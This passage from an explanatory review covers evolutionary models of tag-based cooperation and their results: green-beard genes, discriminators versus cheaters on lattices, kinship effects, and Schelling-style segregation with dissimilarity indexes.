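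The tie-breaking rule matters most when nobody is helping yet, because everyone scores zero and every comparison is a tie. If the agent making the comparison always wins ties, each agent leaves exactly one offspring and no tag becomes more common. If a coin toss decides ties, some tags spread by luck, which is enough to start a cluster.

Edmonds and Hales then changed the model in several ways. The table gives donation rates in per cent. A coin toss settles ties in every column except the first.

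| Pairings | Original results | Coin toss for ties | Tolerance fixed at zero | Slight noise in inherited tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 12.1 |

With three pairings, fixing every tolerance at zero did not reduce cooperation, so cooperation did not depend on tolerance for slightly different tags. Agents with different tags almost never helped each other. Cooperation nearly vanished when offspring inherited their parent's tag with a tiny error. It vanished completely when Edmonds and Hales required the difference in tags to be less than the tolerance, rather than less than or equal to it.

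Both of these changes bring back the cheater that Roberts and Sherratt had introduced. If no two agents have exactly the same tag, an agent with zero tolerance helps nobody. Such an agent also helps nobody under the stricter comparison, because a difference of zero is not less than a tolerance of zero. Edmonds and Hales concluded that the model supports a narrower claim than the original, namely that compulsory help between agents with identical tags can establish cooperation, provided that groups of such agents can copy themselves exactly.

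Kroumi's discriminators can help imperfect matches and still do well against cheaters, but they face no competition from slightly more selective types. In the model of Riolo and colleagues, such types keep appearing and outcompete less selective ones.

The damage also depends on what kind of cheater the model allows. With 100 agents, three pairings, a cost of 0.1 and the original mutation rate of one in ten, simulations give these averages over the last 1,000 generations:

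| What the most selfish agent can do | Donation rate |
|---|---|
| Refuse everyone except agents with an identical tag | 73.8% |
| Refuse everyone, until a small rise in tolerance restores helping | 3.8% |
| Switch helping off through a separate trait, which mutation can switch on again | 1.6% |
| Switch helping off permanently | 0.0% |

Riolo and colleagues had reported in their reply that cooperation also emerged when they added a separate trait for never helping, but the third row shows very little cooperation at this mutation rate. The zero in the last row is partly a result of the model's design, since nobody can start helping again once the last helper has gone. Chance explains little of the result, because the cheaters usually took over within 10 to 20 generations. A permanent cheater is a reasonable model of a different species that imitates its host's signals, such as a bird that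 lays its eggs in other birds' nests. It is less suitable for people, because they can change their minds.

### Staying ahead of the cheaters

If cheaters eventually take over every tag group, cooperation depends on how fast discriminators can establish new groups. Their success depends partly on chance, because a new tag starts with a single bearer. Traulsen (2008), in *Mechanisms for similarity based cooperation*, analysed two tag models in finite populations because random drift matters in both.

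In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, Traulsen and Nowak (2007) worked out the speed that discriminators need. Their model has K possible tags. An individual with any tag is either a discriminator, who helps only those with exactly the same tag, or a cheater, who helps nobody. Any two individuals can meet. Each individual compares payoffs with another chosen at random and is more likely to copy one who is doing better. Occasionally an individual mutates to a different type.

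Suppose everyone is a discriminator with a red tag. A red cheater appears, does better than the rest, and is copied until everyone is a red cheater and earns nothing. Then a mutation produces a blue discriminator. She has nobody to help and nobody helps her, so she also earns nothing, and anyone who copies her does so only by chance. If somebody does, the two blue discriminators help each other and begin to outperform the red cheaters. Blue discriminators then spread until a blue cheater appears. In one simulated run with 50 individuals, red cheaters took over after about 1,200 time steps, blue discriminators after 4,500, and blue cheaters began to invade at about 6,000.

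If mutations are rare, one type has usually taken over before the next appears, so it is enough to study contests between two types at a time. Two kinds of contest matter, and these are the payoffs in each:

| | Against a discriminator | Against a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| **Same tag: discriminator** | b − c | −c |
| **Same tag: cheater** | b | 0 |
| **Different tags: discriminator** | b − c | 0 |
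| **Different tags: cheater** | 0 | 0 |

Under weak selection, the type with the advantage is the one that would do better if each made up half of the population. That is the type with the larger sum of its payoffs against discriminators and against cheaters. When the two types have the same tag, the discriminator's total is b − 2c and the cheater's is b, so the discriminator is behind by 2c. When their tags differ, the discriminator is ahead by b − c.

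Let u be the rate of mutations that change only an individual's strategy, and v the rate of those that change both strategy and tag. The first kind leads to contests with the same tag and the second to contests with different tags. Discriminators are more common than cheaters in the long run if v(b − c) > 2uc, which is the same as

b/c > 1 + 2u/v

Cooperation is easier to sustain when individuals who change strategy usually change tag as well. If there are K tags and all changes of type are equally likely, an individual who changes strategy is K − 1 times as likely to change tag as to keep it. The ratio of benefit to cost must then exceed (K + 1)/(K − 1), which is 3 with two tags, 1.5 with five, and 1.22 with ten. With very many tags, cooperation needs only a benefit greater than its cost.

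Traulsen and Nowak consider equal rates plausible for culture. A gardener who sees that red hats no longer identify helpers may put on a blue one and decide to start helping again. Such a joint change is harder genetically, because if separate genes control tag and strategy, both have to mutate at once. If the tag consists of ten sites, each with two possible states, and any site mutates once in a thousand births, Traulsen and Nowak's formula requires the benefit to be about 201 times the cost. The required benefit is much lower if a single gene affects both traits. If half of the sites that determine strategy also affect the tag, it is 3 times the cost.

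This analysis includes the true cheaters that the original model of Riolo and colleagues left out, and it supports their point about turnover. But the thresholds apply only when mutations are rare and the population is not too large. A very large population, or one with many mutations, always has a few cheaters with every tag, so no tag is safe for a new group of discriminators. In simulations with higher mutation rates, cooperation therefore needed a larger benefit. Like the earlier thresholds for weak selection, these concern only the long-run average, so there may still be long periods without any cooperation.

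Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen named this succession of colours "chromodynamics". In *Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (2006), they reached a more optimistic conclusion about separate genes. Their model was unstable and altruism disappeared when tag and helping were always inherited together, but many tags coexisted when the link was loose enough for the two to separate and recombine. Cheaters might undermine helping within one colour, but helpers with other colours survived and could spread.

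Traulsen and Nowak argue that loose linkage relies on spatial structure to sustain cooperation, because separate genes give a very high threshold when everyone meets at random. Loose linkage is therefore not a general solution for the randomly mixing populations considered here. Individuals in Jansen and van Baalen's model do interact locally, but tags produced high levels of cooperation even where local interaction alone would have produced none.

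### Markers that are hard to fake

Discriminators would not have to keep changing their tag if cheaters could not copy it. Gardner and West (2010), in *Greenbeards*, show that a gene for cooperation could spread from any starting frequency with such a marker. Suppose that a share p of the population carries a green-beard gene, and that its carriers help only each other. A carrier meets another carrier with probability p, so helping lowers her own fitness by pc on average and raises the fitness of other carriers by pb. Because the whole benefit goes to carriers, the relatedness r in Hamilton's rule is 1 at that gene, however much the rest of their genomes differ. The gene spreads if p(b − c) > 0, which is true for any p above zero as long as b > c.

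The condition depends on carriers avoiding the cost when they meet non-carriers. If they bear the cost c in every encounter but only other carriers can use the help, the condition becomes b/c > 1/p. A gene carried by one individual in ten would then need a benefit more than ten times the cost.

Gardner and West call cheaters who display the marker without helping "falsebeards". They think green beards are unlikely to be important in humans or social insects because falsebeards can so easily take over. They expect most green beards to be found in microorganisms, where one molecule can be both the marker and the means of helping.

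*A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* describes such a case. The gene, *gsf2*, codes for a protein on the cell surface that binds to sugar chains on other cells. In acid, cells produce more of it and stick together in protective clumps, but producing it slows their growth under normal conditions. A cell that stopped making the protein would stop helping, but it would also lose its marker and its ability to recognise others. A falsebeard would need a mutation that separated these functions.

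Cells without the gene can still cheat by getting caught in a clump. In the experiments, they reduced the growth of the carriers. But in mixtures that began with equal numbers of both types, carriers made up more than 80 per cent of the clumped cells after 36 hours and less than 20 per cent of those floating free. When non-carriers started at about 1 per cent of the population, their share fell under acid stress and stayed about the same without it.

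This protection is imperfect. The 80 per cent comes from a strain engineered to produce the protein on demand, and when ordinary cells clumped in weak acid, the clumps included many non-carriers. Still, a similar solution has evolved at least twice. Smukalla, Caldara and colleagues (2008), in *FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation*, found that carriers of a different gene in brewer's yeast also stick preferentially to each other, regardless of how closely related they are otherwise. The two genes have no detectable sequence similarity.

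A marker can also resist cheating when cheaters can fake it but are harmed by carrying it. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells until food runs out. The cells then gather into a small structure, where about 80 per cent become spores and the rest die forming a stalk that helps the spores disperse. Two neighbouring genes control which cells cooperate with each other. *tgrC1* produces a signal on the cell surface, and *tgrB1* produces the receptor that recognises it. Both genes vary greatly between strains, so they act something like a set of tags.

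Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, created falsebeards by disabling the receptor and leaving the signal intact. In an equal mixture with normal cells, these mutants largely avoided becoming part of the stalk. They produced seven times as many spores as they did alone, while their partners produced 24 per cent fewer. The mutants could exploit only partners with a matching signal, so strains with a different signal were safe from them, much as blue discriminators are safe from red cheaters.

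However, fewer than 3 per cent of the mutants formed spores when they developed alone, with no one to exploit, because the receptor is also needed for normal development. In the tag models, cheaters who meet only each other are no worse off than anyone else in a population without cooperation, whereas these mutants nearly fail to reproduce. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues suggest that this is why such mutations do not appear in the wild strains sequenced so far.

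The two genes also seem to matter outside the laboratory, since differences in them correlate well with how wild strains of the amoeba separate from one another. *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* notes that, for most proposed helping green beards, there is little evidence that they explain who cooperates with whom in nature.

People have no known equivalent of a protein that makes its bearer help, but they do have tags that take effort to copy. In their reply to Roberts and Sherratt, Riolo and colleagues suggested that an accent or a language may resist invasion better than a tag that anyone can pick up. An outsider can simply buy a green hat but may need years to learn a village accent, though the accent offers no protection against a cheater who grew up in the village.

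## What does living among neighbours add, and is kinship doing the work?

People with the same village accent tend to live near one another and share ancestors. Models with random meetings leave this out, because any individual may meet any other and offspring do not grow up beside their parents. On a lattice, where individuals interact with neighbours on adjacent sites and leave their offspring there, discriminators can resist being displaced by cheaters with only a few tags, even if the cheaters carry the same tags. Researchers disagree about whether this is due to the tags or to the relatives who surround the discriminators.

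### Four colours on a grid

*Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006) places agents on a 50 by 50 grid whose edges wrap around, so that every site has four neighbours. Each agent has one of four colours and two rules, one for whether to help its own colour and one for whether to help all other colours. Together the rules give the usual four strategies: universal cooperators, discriminators, cheaters, and agents that help only other colours. The model has no built-in preference for one's own colour, and agents can cheat others of their own colour.

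The grid starts empty, and each period has four steps:

1. Immigration: one agent with random traits arrives.
2. Interaction: every agent starts the period with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing. It then decides whether to help each of its neighbours. Helping lowers its own chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3.
3. Reproduction: in random order, each agent reproduces with the probability it has reached, provided that an adjacent site is empty. The offspring goes there and inherits all three traits, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of mutating.
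4. Death: each agent dies with a probability of 10 per cent.

Hammond and Axelrod ran this simulation ten times, for 2,000 periods each, and averaged the results from the last 100 periods. About 76 per cent of agents were discriminators, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Another 13 per cent were universal cooperators, 9 per cent were cheaters and 2 per cent helped only other colours. Agents helped in 74 per cent of their decisions, because most discriminators had neighbours of their own colour.

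To find out what the lattice and the colours each contributed, Hammond and Axelrod also ran the model without one or both of them:

| | Cooperators of either kind | Decisions to help |
|---|---|---|
| Random meetings, no tags | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Random meetings, four colours | 22.0% | 14.5% |
| Lattice, no tags | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| Lattice, four colours | 89.0% | 74.2% |
| Lattice, no tags, doubled cost | 13.7% | 14.0% |
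| Lattice, four colours, doubled cost | 68.0% | 56.1% |

At the usual cost of helping, there is as much help on the lattice without colours as with them. Colours increase the number of cooperators, but most of these are discriminators, who refuse to help neighbours of other colours. When the cost is doubled, cooperation survives with colours but nearly disappears without them. Without colours, cooperators can make up at least half of the population as long as the cost is below 47 per cent of the benefit. Colours raise that limit to 78 per cent.

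Colours do little to sustain cooperation without the lattice. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, discriminators escape cheaters when an individual changes colour and strategy at once, but in this paper's model the two traits mutate separately, so a joint change is rare.

Cooperation on the lattice with colours persists under several other changes. Agents help in 78 per cent of decisions if there are two colours instead of four, and in 69 per cent if they misjudge one neighbour in ten. If half of all interactions are with random agents instead of neighbours, the rate falls to 58 per cent, compared with 44 per cent without tags. Cooperation also takes over a grid that starts full of cheaters.

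### How a region of discriminators spreads

Offspring are born next to their parents, so the descendants of early immigrants form regions that each have a single colour and strategy. As the grid fills up, these regions meet, and their agents compete for the sites that open up when others die.

Suppose that a blue agent and a red agent are next to the same empty site, on the border between their regions. Each has two neighbours from its own region and one from the other region. The payoffs above give them these chances of reproducing:

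| Blue agent against red agent | Usual cost | Doubled cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator against cheater | 16% v 12% | 14% v 12% |
| Universal cooperator against cheater | 15% v 15% | 12% v 15% |
| Discriminator against universal cooperator | 19% v 15% | 17% v 12% |

The discriminator beats the cheater because the two blue agents behind it help it, while the cheater has only other cheaters behind it. A universal cooperator gets the same help from behind but also helps the cheater in front. At the usual cost of helping, it therefore only ties with the cheater, and at double that cost it loses. Every cooperator on a lattice without tags is a universal cooperator, which helps to explain why cooperation collapses there when the cost of helping is high.

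A blue cheater is a greater danger to blue discriminators than a red cheater is. A blue cheater next to two discriminators has an 18 per cent chance of reproducing, compared with 16 per cent for a discriminator in the same place. Cheaters therefore spread through the blue region at first. But their offspring settle beside them, and they soon form a patch where nobody receives help. Red discriminators next to the patch can then take it over. Hammond and Axelrod note that a cheater has more offspring on average than a discriminator in the same region, but fewer grandchildren.

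This is the same turnover as in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but it happens in different places at different times. The colour that takes over does not have to start from a single discriminator, because an established region of another colour is usually nearby.

### Cheaters or universal cooperators?

Discriminators outnumber universal cooperators by almost six to one, and their advantage over cheaters does not by itself explain this. *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?* (Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, 2009) compares two explanations. Discriminators may contain cheaters better because they give nothing to agents of other colours, or they may gain directly from universal cooperators by accepting help across the border without returning it.

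Both explanations predict that discriminators will pull ahead when regions begin to meet, and they did. In 50 runs, discriminators and universal cooperators increased at a similar rate until about period 300, when the population levelled off at just under 1,600. Universal cooperators, which had led for a long time in about half of the runs, then declined.

Shultz and colleagues next removed strategies from the model. Without discriminators, universal cooperators kept cheaters down about as well as discriminators did without universal cooperators. When the same group repeated the experiment, the average populations were:

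| | Main cooperators | Cheaters | Agents that help only other colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without discriminators | 1,368 | 115 | 150 |
| Without universal cooperators | 1,395 | 139 | 32 |

Universal cooperators can therefore contain cheaters at the usual cost, and mainly discriminators reduce the number of universal cooperators. Shultz and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.99 between the numbers of discriminators and universal cooperators after period 300, which hardly changes when they control for the number of cheaters. This is weaker evidence, because once the population has stopped growing, any increase in its largest group must be matched by a decrease in the others.

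Another set of runs allowed only two strategies at a time, which unintentionally gave universal cooperators an advantage over cheaters. A universal cooperator has to change both of its rules to become a cheater, and the program ignored any mutation that produced a banned strategy, so both rules had to mutate at once. A discriminator could become a cheater by changing only one rule.

Kaznatcheev and Shultz later modified the explanation based on exploitation in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It* (2011). They found that cooperation also declined on a full grid without tags, unless helpers gave up very little. That grid had no discriminators, so universal cooperators can decline without being exploited by them. They concluded that discriminators maintain their numbers with help from universal cooperators, who have no similar way to maintain theirs.

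Which explanation matters more probably depends on the cost of helping. At the usual cost, universal cooperators can deal with cheaters, and discriminators gain mostly at the cooperators' expense. When helping is expensive, the border payoffs suggest that refusing cheaters of other colours matters more. The evidence is mixed, though, because universal cooperators in the runs with restricted strategies still did well against cheaters when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, perhaps partly because of the mutation rule.

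### Offspring beside their parents

Kaznatcheev and Shultz compared four versions of the model, which differed in whether they included tags and whether offspring were placed next to their parents or at random. They ran each version 30 times for 1,000 periods at each of six benefit-to-cost ratios.

When offspring went to random sites, cooperation did not develop with or without tags. When they stayed next to their parents, it rose to about the same peak with tags as without. After the grid had filled up, cooperation without tags fell to more than 40 percentage points below the level with tags if the benefit of helping was twice the cost. If the benefit was four times the cost, the gap was less than 10 points. Living near one's parents therefore started cooperation, and tags preserved it when the benefit of helping was small relative to its cost.

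Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004) had reached a similar view in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, which treated favouritism on the lattice as a way of recognising relatives. An animal that recognises relatives by comparing others' scent with its own is showing what biologists call the "armpit effect". In the paper's version of the model, agents helped in 91 per cent of interactions, but in less than 1 per cent if either offspring were placed at random or partners were drawn from random places.

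Relatedness, the r in Hamilton's rule, was measured directly from the simulation. It was 0.33 between neighbours of the same colour and about zero between neighbours of different colours. Because the benefit of helping was three times the cost, selection favours helping when r is above one third. Relatedness was therefore close to this threshold for neighbours of the same colour and well below it for neighbours of different colours.

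About 91 per cent of agents in the population help their own colour. Even with an r of only 0.33, the formula for assortment therefore implies that about 94 per cent of a helper's neighbours of the same colour would be helpers too, compared with 61 per cent of a cheater's.

Relatedness (r) was much higher early on, reaching 0.63 after 25 generations, when the regions were small. It fell as the regions grew, because neighbours in a large region may have parents who lived far apart. Axelrod and colleagues explain that this limits cooperation. When helpers succeed, their regions grow and relatedness falls, and helping one's own colour stops spreading once r has fallen to about c/b.

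### How well colour identifies relatives

Colour is a good sign of relatedness on Hammond and Axelrod's lattice, although they describe it as weak and possibly deceptive. If "relatives" are agents descended from the same immigrant, 75 per cent of all neighbouring pairs are relatives, compared with 89 per cent of neighbouring pairs of the same colour. It is even rarer for neighbouring relatives to differ in colour, since 95 per cent of them have the same colour, as do 99.5 per cent of neighbouring parents and offspring.

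A discriminator therefore avoids helping most unrelated neighbours and almost never refuses a relative. A universal cooperator helps everyone, including the quarter of its neighbours who are unrelated to it.

Helping one's own colour has an advantage here only because colour indicates ancestry, so discriminators do worse when colour stops tracking descent. When 30 per cent of offspring have a different colour from their parent, universal cooperators become more common than discriminators. At 60 per cent, even agents that help only other colours outnumber discriminators, because more of an agent's relatives now have other colours.

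Agents that discriminate by colour also lose to agents with better information. When some agents can recognise descendants of their own ancestor and help only them, they come to make up 76 per cent of the population, and those that discriminate by colour fall to 16 per cent. The gap shrinks as the number of colours rises. With 36 colours it is below ten points, because most immigrants then bring a colour that none of their neighbours has.

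The last result makes the contest between family recognisers and colour discriminators less one-sided than it looks. In the simulation, the sign that identifies an ancestor is also a tag, with an unlimited number of values, and agents can read it perfectly without any penalty. Family recognisers beat colour discriminators much as cooperation did better in Kroumi's models when there were more phenotypes. Coarse markers could still be useful where nothing finer is available, but for the same reason as the family sign.

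### Larger neighbourhoods and biased meetings

Four neighbours, most of them relatives, are a poor model of human social life. Discriminators do best with six neighbours, when they make up 77 per cent of the population. With sixteen, they and the cheaters are equally common. Discriminators can remain the most common type with slightly more neighbours in a small-world network, where agents sit in a circle and have ties to those nearest to them, except for a few ties that are replaced by random ones. They do so with up to 20 neighbours if 5 per cent of ties are random, but only up to four if all ties are random.

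It might seem that people could do without small neighbourhoods by choosing to meet their own kind. This can be tested by removing the lattice and letting agents meet anyone, with a bias towards their own colour:

| Number of colours | How much likelier an agent is to meet a given agent of its own colour | Discriminators | Universal cooperators | Cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 times | 16% | 6% | 63% |
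| 4 | 10 times | 11% | 6% | 59% |
| 100 | 99 times | 37% | 20% | 27% |

With four colours, a stronger bias makes discriminators less common. Each colour contains many unrelated agents, including cheaters, so meeting more agents of their own colour does not bring enough helpers together. With 100 colours, a colour is often a single family, and discriminators become the largest group.

Without the lattice or any bias, agents that help only their own colour may succeed mostly because they give less, rather than because of whom they help. With four colours and random meetings, 23 per cent of agents help only their own colour and 10 per cent help only other colours. With two colours, the shares are about 15 and 14 per cent. When there are four colours, agents that help only their own colour help fewer others and so give up less, but when there are two, both kinds help about equally often.

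Another valid objection to the lattice model is that its agents do not really face a prisoner's dilemma, because agents that help are surrounded by helpers and do better than those that do not. But this objection applies to anything that sustains cooperation through assortment. The findings about ancestry are a stronger criticism because they show what produces r in this model.

### Why removing groups can increase cooperation

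In *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, Bausch (2015) removed the groups from Hammond and Axelrod's model and found more cooperation. This seems to contradict the doubled-cost result, in which agents help four times as often with tags as without them.

The cost of helping probably explains most of the difference. At the usual cost, one third of the benefit, Hammond and Axelrod's own cooperation rates were nearly the same without tags (75.3 per cent) as with them (74.2 per cent). Universal cooperators can survive at this cost without tags, so adding tags mainly leads agents to refuse to help neighbours whose tags differ from their own. When the cost rises to two thirds of the benefit, universal cooperators largely disappear without tags, so a population that helps only within its groups helps far more.

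The rule for placing offspring matters as well. Bausch varied it and found that small changes had large effects on how often favouritism evolved. The two models by Axelrod and his colleagues illustrate this, because both set the cost at one third of the benefit:

| | Help without tags | Help with four colours |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring only on adjacent sites (2006) | 75% | 74% |
| Offspring on the nearest free site, even if distant (2004) | 16% | 91% |

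The 2004 version also keeps the population at exactly 2,000 and has a lower mutation rate, so placement may not account for the whole difference. But within that version, when Axelrod and colleagues reduced the share of empty sites from 20 to 10 per cent, offspring settled further from their parents and the rate of help fell from 91 to 60 per cent.

Tags may add nothing or be essential, even when the payoffs are the same. Bausch concludes that favouritism in these models depends on frequent interaction with close relatives, and that local interaction alone is not enough.

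### Sites that nobody can occupy

Empty sites in these models eventually fill up. In their 2025 study of fragmented habitats, Zhang and colleagues made some sites permanently uninhabitable. They kept the number of uninhabitable sites constant and varied how closely those sites clustered, the number of tags, and the cost of cooperating.

Discriminators usually succeed on a lattice. But when there were many tags, the cost was low, and the empty sites were scattered or only moderately clustered, universal cooperators came to dominate and discriminators became rare, even when other strategies had a better start.

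The agents play a snowdrift game instead of a donation game. In this game, snow blocks the road for two drivers. Each would prefer the other to clear it, but clearing it alone is better than staying stuck. If b is the value of getting home and c the work of clearing the road, a driver who works alone gets b − c, two who share the work get b − c/2 each, and two who refuse get nothing.

Refusing a partner of another colour always saves c in a donation game, but in a snowdrift game it can leave an agent worse off, because two discriminators of different colours refuse each other and both stay stuck. With many colours, most random meetings would be of this kind. This probably contributes to the success of universal cooperators in the study, so it is unclear whether scattered empty sites would have the same effect in a donation game. The agents also copy strategies from others instead of leaving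 offspring beside them, so the result is hard to compare with results about kinship.

### Favouritism towards people who are not relatives

In Hammond and Axelrod's model, favouritism evolves without being built in, and it can sustain cooperation when helping requires a large sacrifice. But agents benefit from it because nearby agents of the same colour tend to be relatives. The model does not explain why people favour strangers who merely share a language, a religion or an arbitrary label with them.

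The calculation could still apply to some groups of people who are not biological relatives, because it requires only that individuals acquire their marker and their behaviour from the same source and then stay near others who did the same. A newcomer to a village might learn both the local accent and the habit of watering neighbours' plots from the people next door. Her accent would then be a clue to her behaviour, as colour is on the lattice. If she picked up the accent from her neighbours but her attitude to watering from somewhere else, the accent would be a much weaker clue, and helping her because of it would be little better than helping at random.

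## How does helping only one's own kind separate a population in space?

On Hammond and Axelrod's lattice, regions of one colour form because offspring settle beside their parents. A population can also separate without family ties if individuals move away from neighbours who differ from them, or if they stay where they are and copy the colour and habits of their most successful neighbour. Moving is the older and better-known explanation, and it involves no cooperation.

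### Moving because of the neighbours

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked what happens when people care about the colour of their neighbours and are free to move. His simplest example is a line of 70 people, 35 of each colour, in random order. Each person wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to share their colour. Dissatisfied people take turns moving to the nearest place that meets this condition.

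At first 26 people were dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves everyone was content, and the line consisted of six single-colour blocks of about 12 people each. On average, 81.5 per cent of a person's neighbours shared their colour, although nobody had asked for more than 50 per cent. Thirty people had no neighbours of the other colour. A line of strictly alternating colours would also have satisfied everyone, but people moving one at a time did not arrive at it.

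The population becomes more segregated than anyone wants because each move affects other people. When someone leaves a mixed neighbourhood, those of her own colour who stay have one fewer similar neighbour, and people of the other colour where she arrives have one more neighbour unlike themselves. Either change can make someone else dissatisfied, and that person then moves too.

Schelling found the same on a board of 13 by 16 squares, a third of them empty. When people wanted half of their neighbours to be like themselves, four fifths or more of their neighbours ended up being like them. When they wanted only about a third, the separation was slight, with fewer than three similar neighbours for every two different ones.

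*The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 versions of this model's rules for moving. Under many of them, a mild preference was enough to separate the population. Segregation typically began when agents demanded that 35 to 50 per cent of their neighbours be of their own kind. The figure was about 35 per cent when agents searched the whole grid at random, and about 45 per cent when they took the nearest acceptable site. Ten versions never produced segregation, mostly because agents could see few sites and moved blindly or gave up early. In another 20, segregation disappeared again when agents became very demanding, because acceptable sites were then too rare for agents to settle into groups.

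In most of these models, people dislike having too many neighbours of the other colour. Schelling also tried a version in which they did not mind the other colour but wanted three people of their own colour on the eight surrounding squares. The colours still separated, and just over 75 per cent of neighbours were alike. A discriminator on an allotment is in much the same position, because neighbours with the other hat colour do her no harm, but she needs enough neighbours with her own colour to get her plot watered.

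### Separation without movement

In *Similarity based cooperation and spatial segregation*, this need for support separates agents that never move. Traulsen and Claussen filled every site of a grid with a red or a blue agent. Each agent interacts with its eight neighbours and is either a discriminator, which helps only its own colour, or a universal cooperator, which helps both. The model has no full cheaters, because every agent must help its own colour, as in the original model of Riolo and colleagues. Exploitation occurs only when a discriminator accepts help from a universal cooperator of the other colour.

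After each round, every agent copies both the colour and the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood, so a blue universal cooperator can become a red discriminator in a single step. On the allotment, a gardener who sees that her neighbour in a green hat had the best summer would buy a green hat and stop watering for gardeners in blue hats.

From a random start on an 80 by 80 grid, the population settled within ten rounds into a permanent pattern of red and blue patches in which most agents were discriminators. Both colours survive in separate places on the grid, whereas one would die out if everyone could meet everyone.

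Imitation can turn a mixed area into an area of one colour. Suppose that b = 1, c = 0.3 and all agents are discriminators, so each agent earns 0.7 for every neighbour of its own colour. A blue agent with two blue neighbours and six red ones earns 1.4. If one of those red neighbours has five red neighbours of its own, it earns 3.5, and the blue agent turns red unless another neighbour has earned even more. Nearby reds now earn slightly more and nearby blues slightly less, so the next blue agent is more likely to turn red too. Small local majorities grow in this way, much as they do in Schelling's model, except that agents copy their neighbours' colours instead of moving.

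A three-by-three block of discriminators of the same colour is already safe. The agent in the middle gets help from all eight neighbours and earns 5.6, so they copy it and keep their colour.

The outcome is different if agents cannot copy colours. Jensen and Bornholdt (2017), in *Imitating the winner leads to discrimination*, gave every agent on a lattice a permanent colour and let only strategies spread. Their discriminating strategies named a particular colour, such as "help only blue", whereas those in the other models say "help only my own". The colours could not separate, since nobody moved or changed colour. Instead, when agents strongly preferred to copy their most successful neighbour, agents across whole regions came to help just one colour, so those of other colours helped the favoured group but refused each other.

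The favoured agents earn the most, so their neighbours copy their rule but cannot copy the colour that makes it successful. Agents favoured the local majority colour when the benefit of helping was more than about four times the cost (four is the number of neighbours each agent had), and the local minority colour when the benefit was slightly smaller. Imitating successful discriminators can therefore produce a hierarchy instead of separate territories.

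### Why help stops at the border

Where a red patch meets a blue one along a straight line, each red agent at the edge has five red neighbours and three blue ones. With b = 1 and c = 0.3, and with all five reds helping it, the agent earns the following:

| Red agent at the border | Three blue discriminators | Three blue universal cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| **Discriminator** | 5 − 5 × 0.3 = 3.5 | 8 − 5 × 0.3 = 6.5 |
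| **Universal cooperator** | 5 − 8 × 0.3 = 2.6 | 8 − 8 × 0.3 = 5.6 |

Whatever the blues do, the discriminator is ahead by 0.9, the cost of helping three of them.

Whether the border moves depends on the agents behind it, who have eight neighbours of their own colour and earn 5.6. If both sides discriminate, agents at the border earn 3.5. The highest scorers they can see are behind them, on their own side, so they copy those agents and the border does not move.

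Now suppose the blues along the border are universal cooperators. The red discriminators facing them earn 6.5, which is more than any blue agent earns, so the blues at the border become red discriminators and the red patch advances by one row. If both sides help everyone, all agents earn 5.6, but a single discriminator at the border would earn 6.5, and its neighbours on both sides would copy it.

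A few agents can keep helping across the border if they are scattered. Suppose one blue universal cooperator stands at the edge between blue discriminators. Each red agent opposite gets help from only one blue and earns 6 − 5 × 0.3 = 4.5, less than the 5.6 earned by the blues behind the border. The lone helper then copies its own side, and can keep helping reds if there are universal cooperators behind it. Traulsen and Claussen show that this arrangement is stable if the cost is at most two thirds of the benefit.

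By the same reasoning, two such helpers side by side can survive only if the cost is below one third of the benefit, and three in a row cannot survive however low the cost. So as the cost rises, the number of universal cooperators falls in steps, each at a cost where some local arrangement becomes unstable.

### Measuring the separation

The most widely used measure of segregation is the dissimilarity index. Divide the territory into areas, and let R_j and B_j be the numbers of red and blue agents in area j, with R and B the totals. The index is then

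D = ½ Σ |R_j/R − B_j/B|

where the sum runs over all the areas. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Measures of Residential Segregation*, it is the share of a group that would have to move for every area to have the same percentage of that group as the whole territory. It runs from 0 for complete integration to 1 for complete segregation.

For example, 50 gardeners with green hats and 50 with blue hats might share two fields, with 40 green hats and 10 blue in the north field and 10 green and 40 blue in the south. The north field then holds 80 per cent of the green hats and 20 per cent of the blue, a difference of 0.6. The difference in the south field is also 0.6, so half the sum of the two differences is 0.6. Moving 30 of the 50 green hats (60 per cent) from north to south would make both fields half green and half blue.

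Traulsen and Claussen calculated the index for areas of three by three sites. At a cost of 0.3 it was 0.715, compared with 0.273 for a grid with random colours. If the two colours are equally common overall, the more common colour in an area fills an average of 7.7 of the nine sites in their model and 5.7 on a random grid.

The random grid scores above zero because small areas are uneven by chance, and because an area of nine sites can't be split evenly between red and blue. Carrington and Troske (1997), in *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units*, showed that this effect can be substantial, and modified two common indexes to measure the distance from random allocation instead of from perfect evenness. If random placement counts as 0 and complete separation as 1, the 0.715 becomes about 0.61, which is still strong separation.

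The index does not depend on where the areas are. D would be 1 whether solid red and solid blue blocks of nine sites alternated like the squares of a chessboard or all the reds lived in one half of the grid and all the blues in the other. The U.S. Census Bureau therefore distinguishes evenness, which D measures, from clustering, the extent to which areas occupied by the same group border one another.

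A second measure, the correlation length λ, roughly indicates how large the patches are. Two agents close together usually have the same colour, but the probability of this falls with distance. The amount by which it exceeds chance is roughly proportional to e^(−d/λ), where d is the distance between the agents. At a distance of λ, about 37 per cent of this excess remains.

The cost of helping has little effect on either measure:

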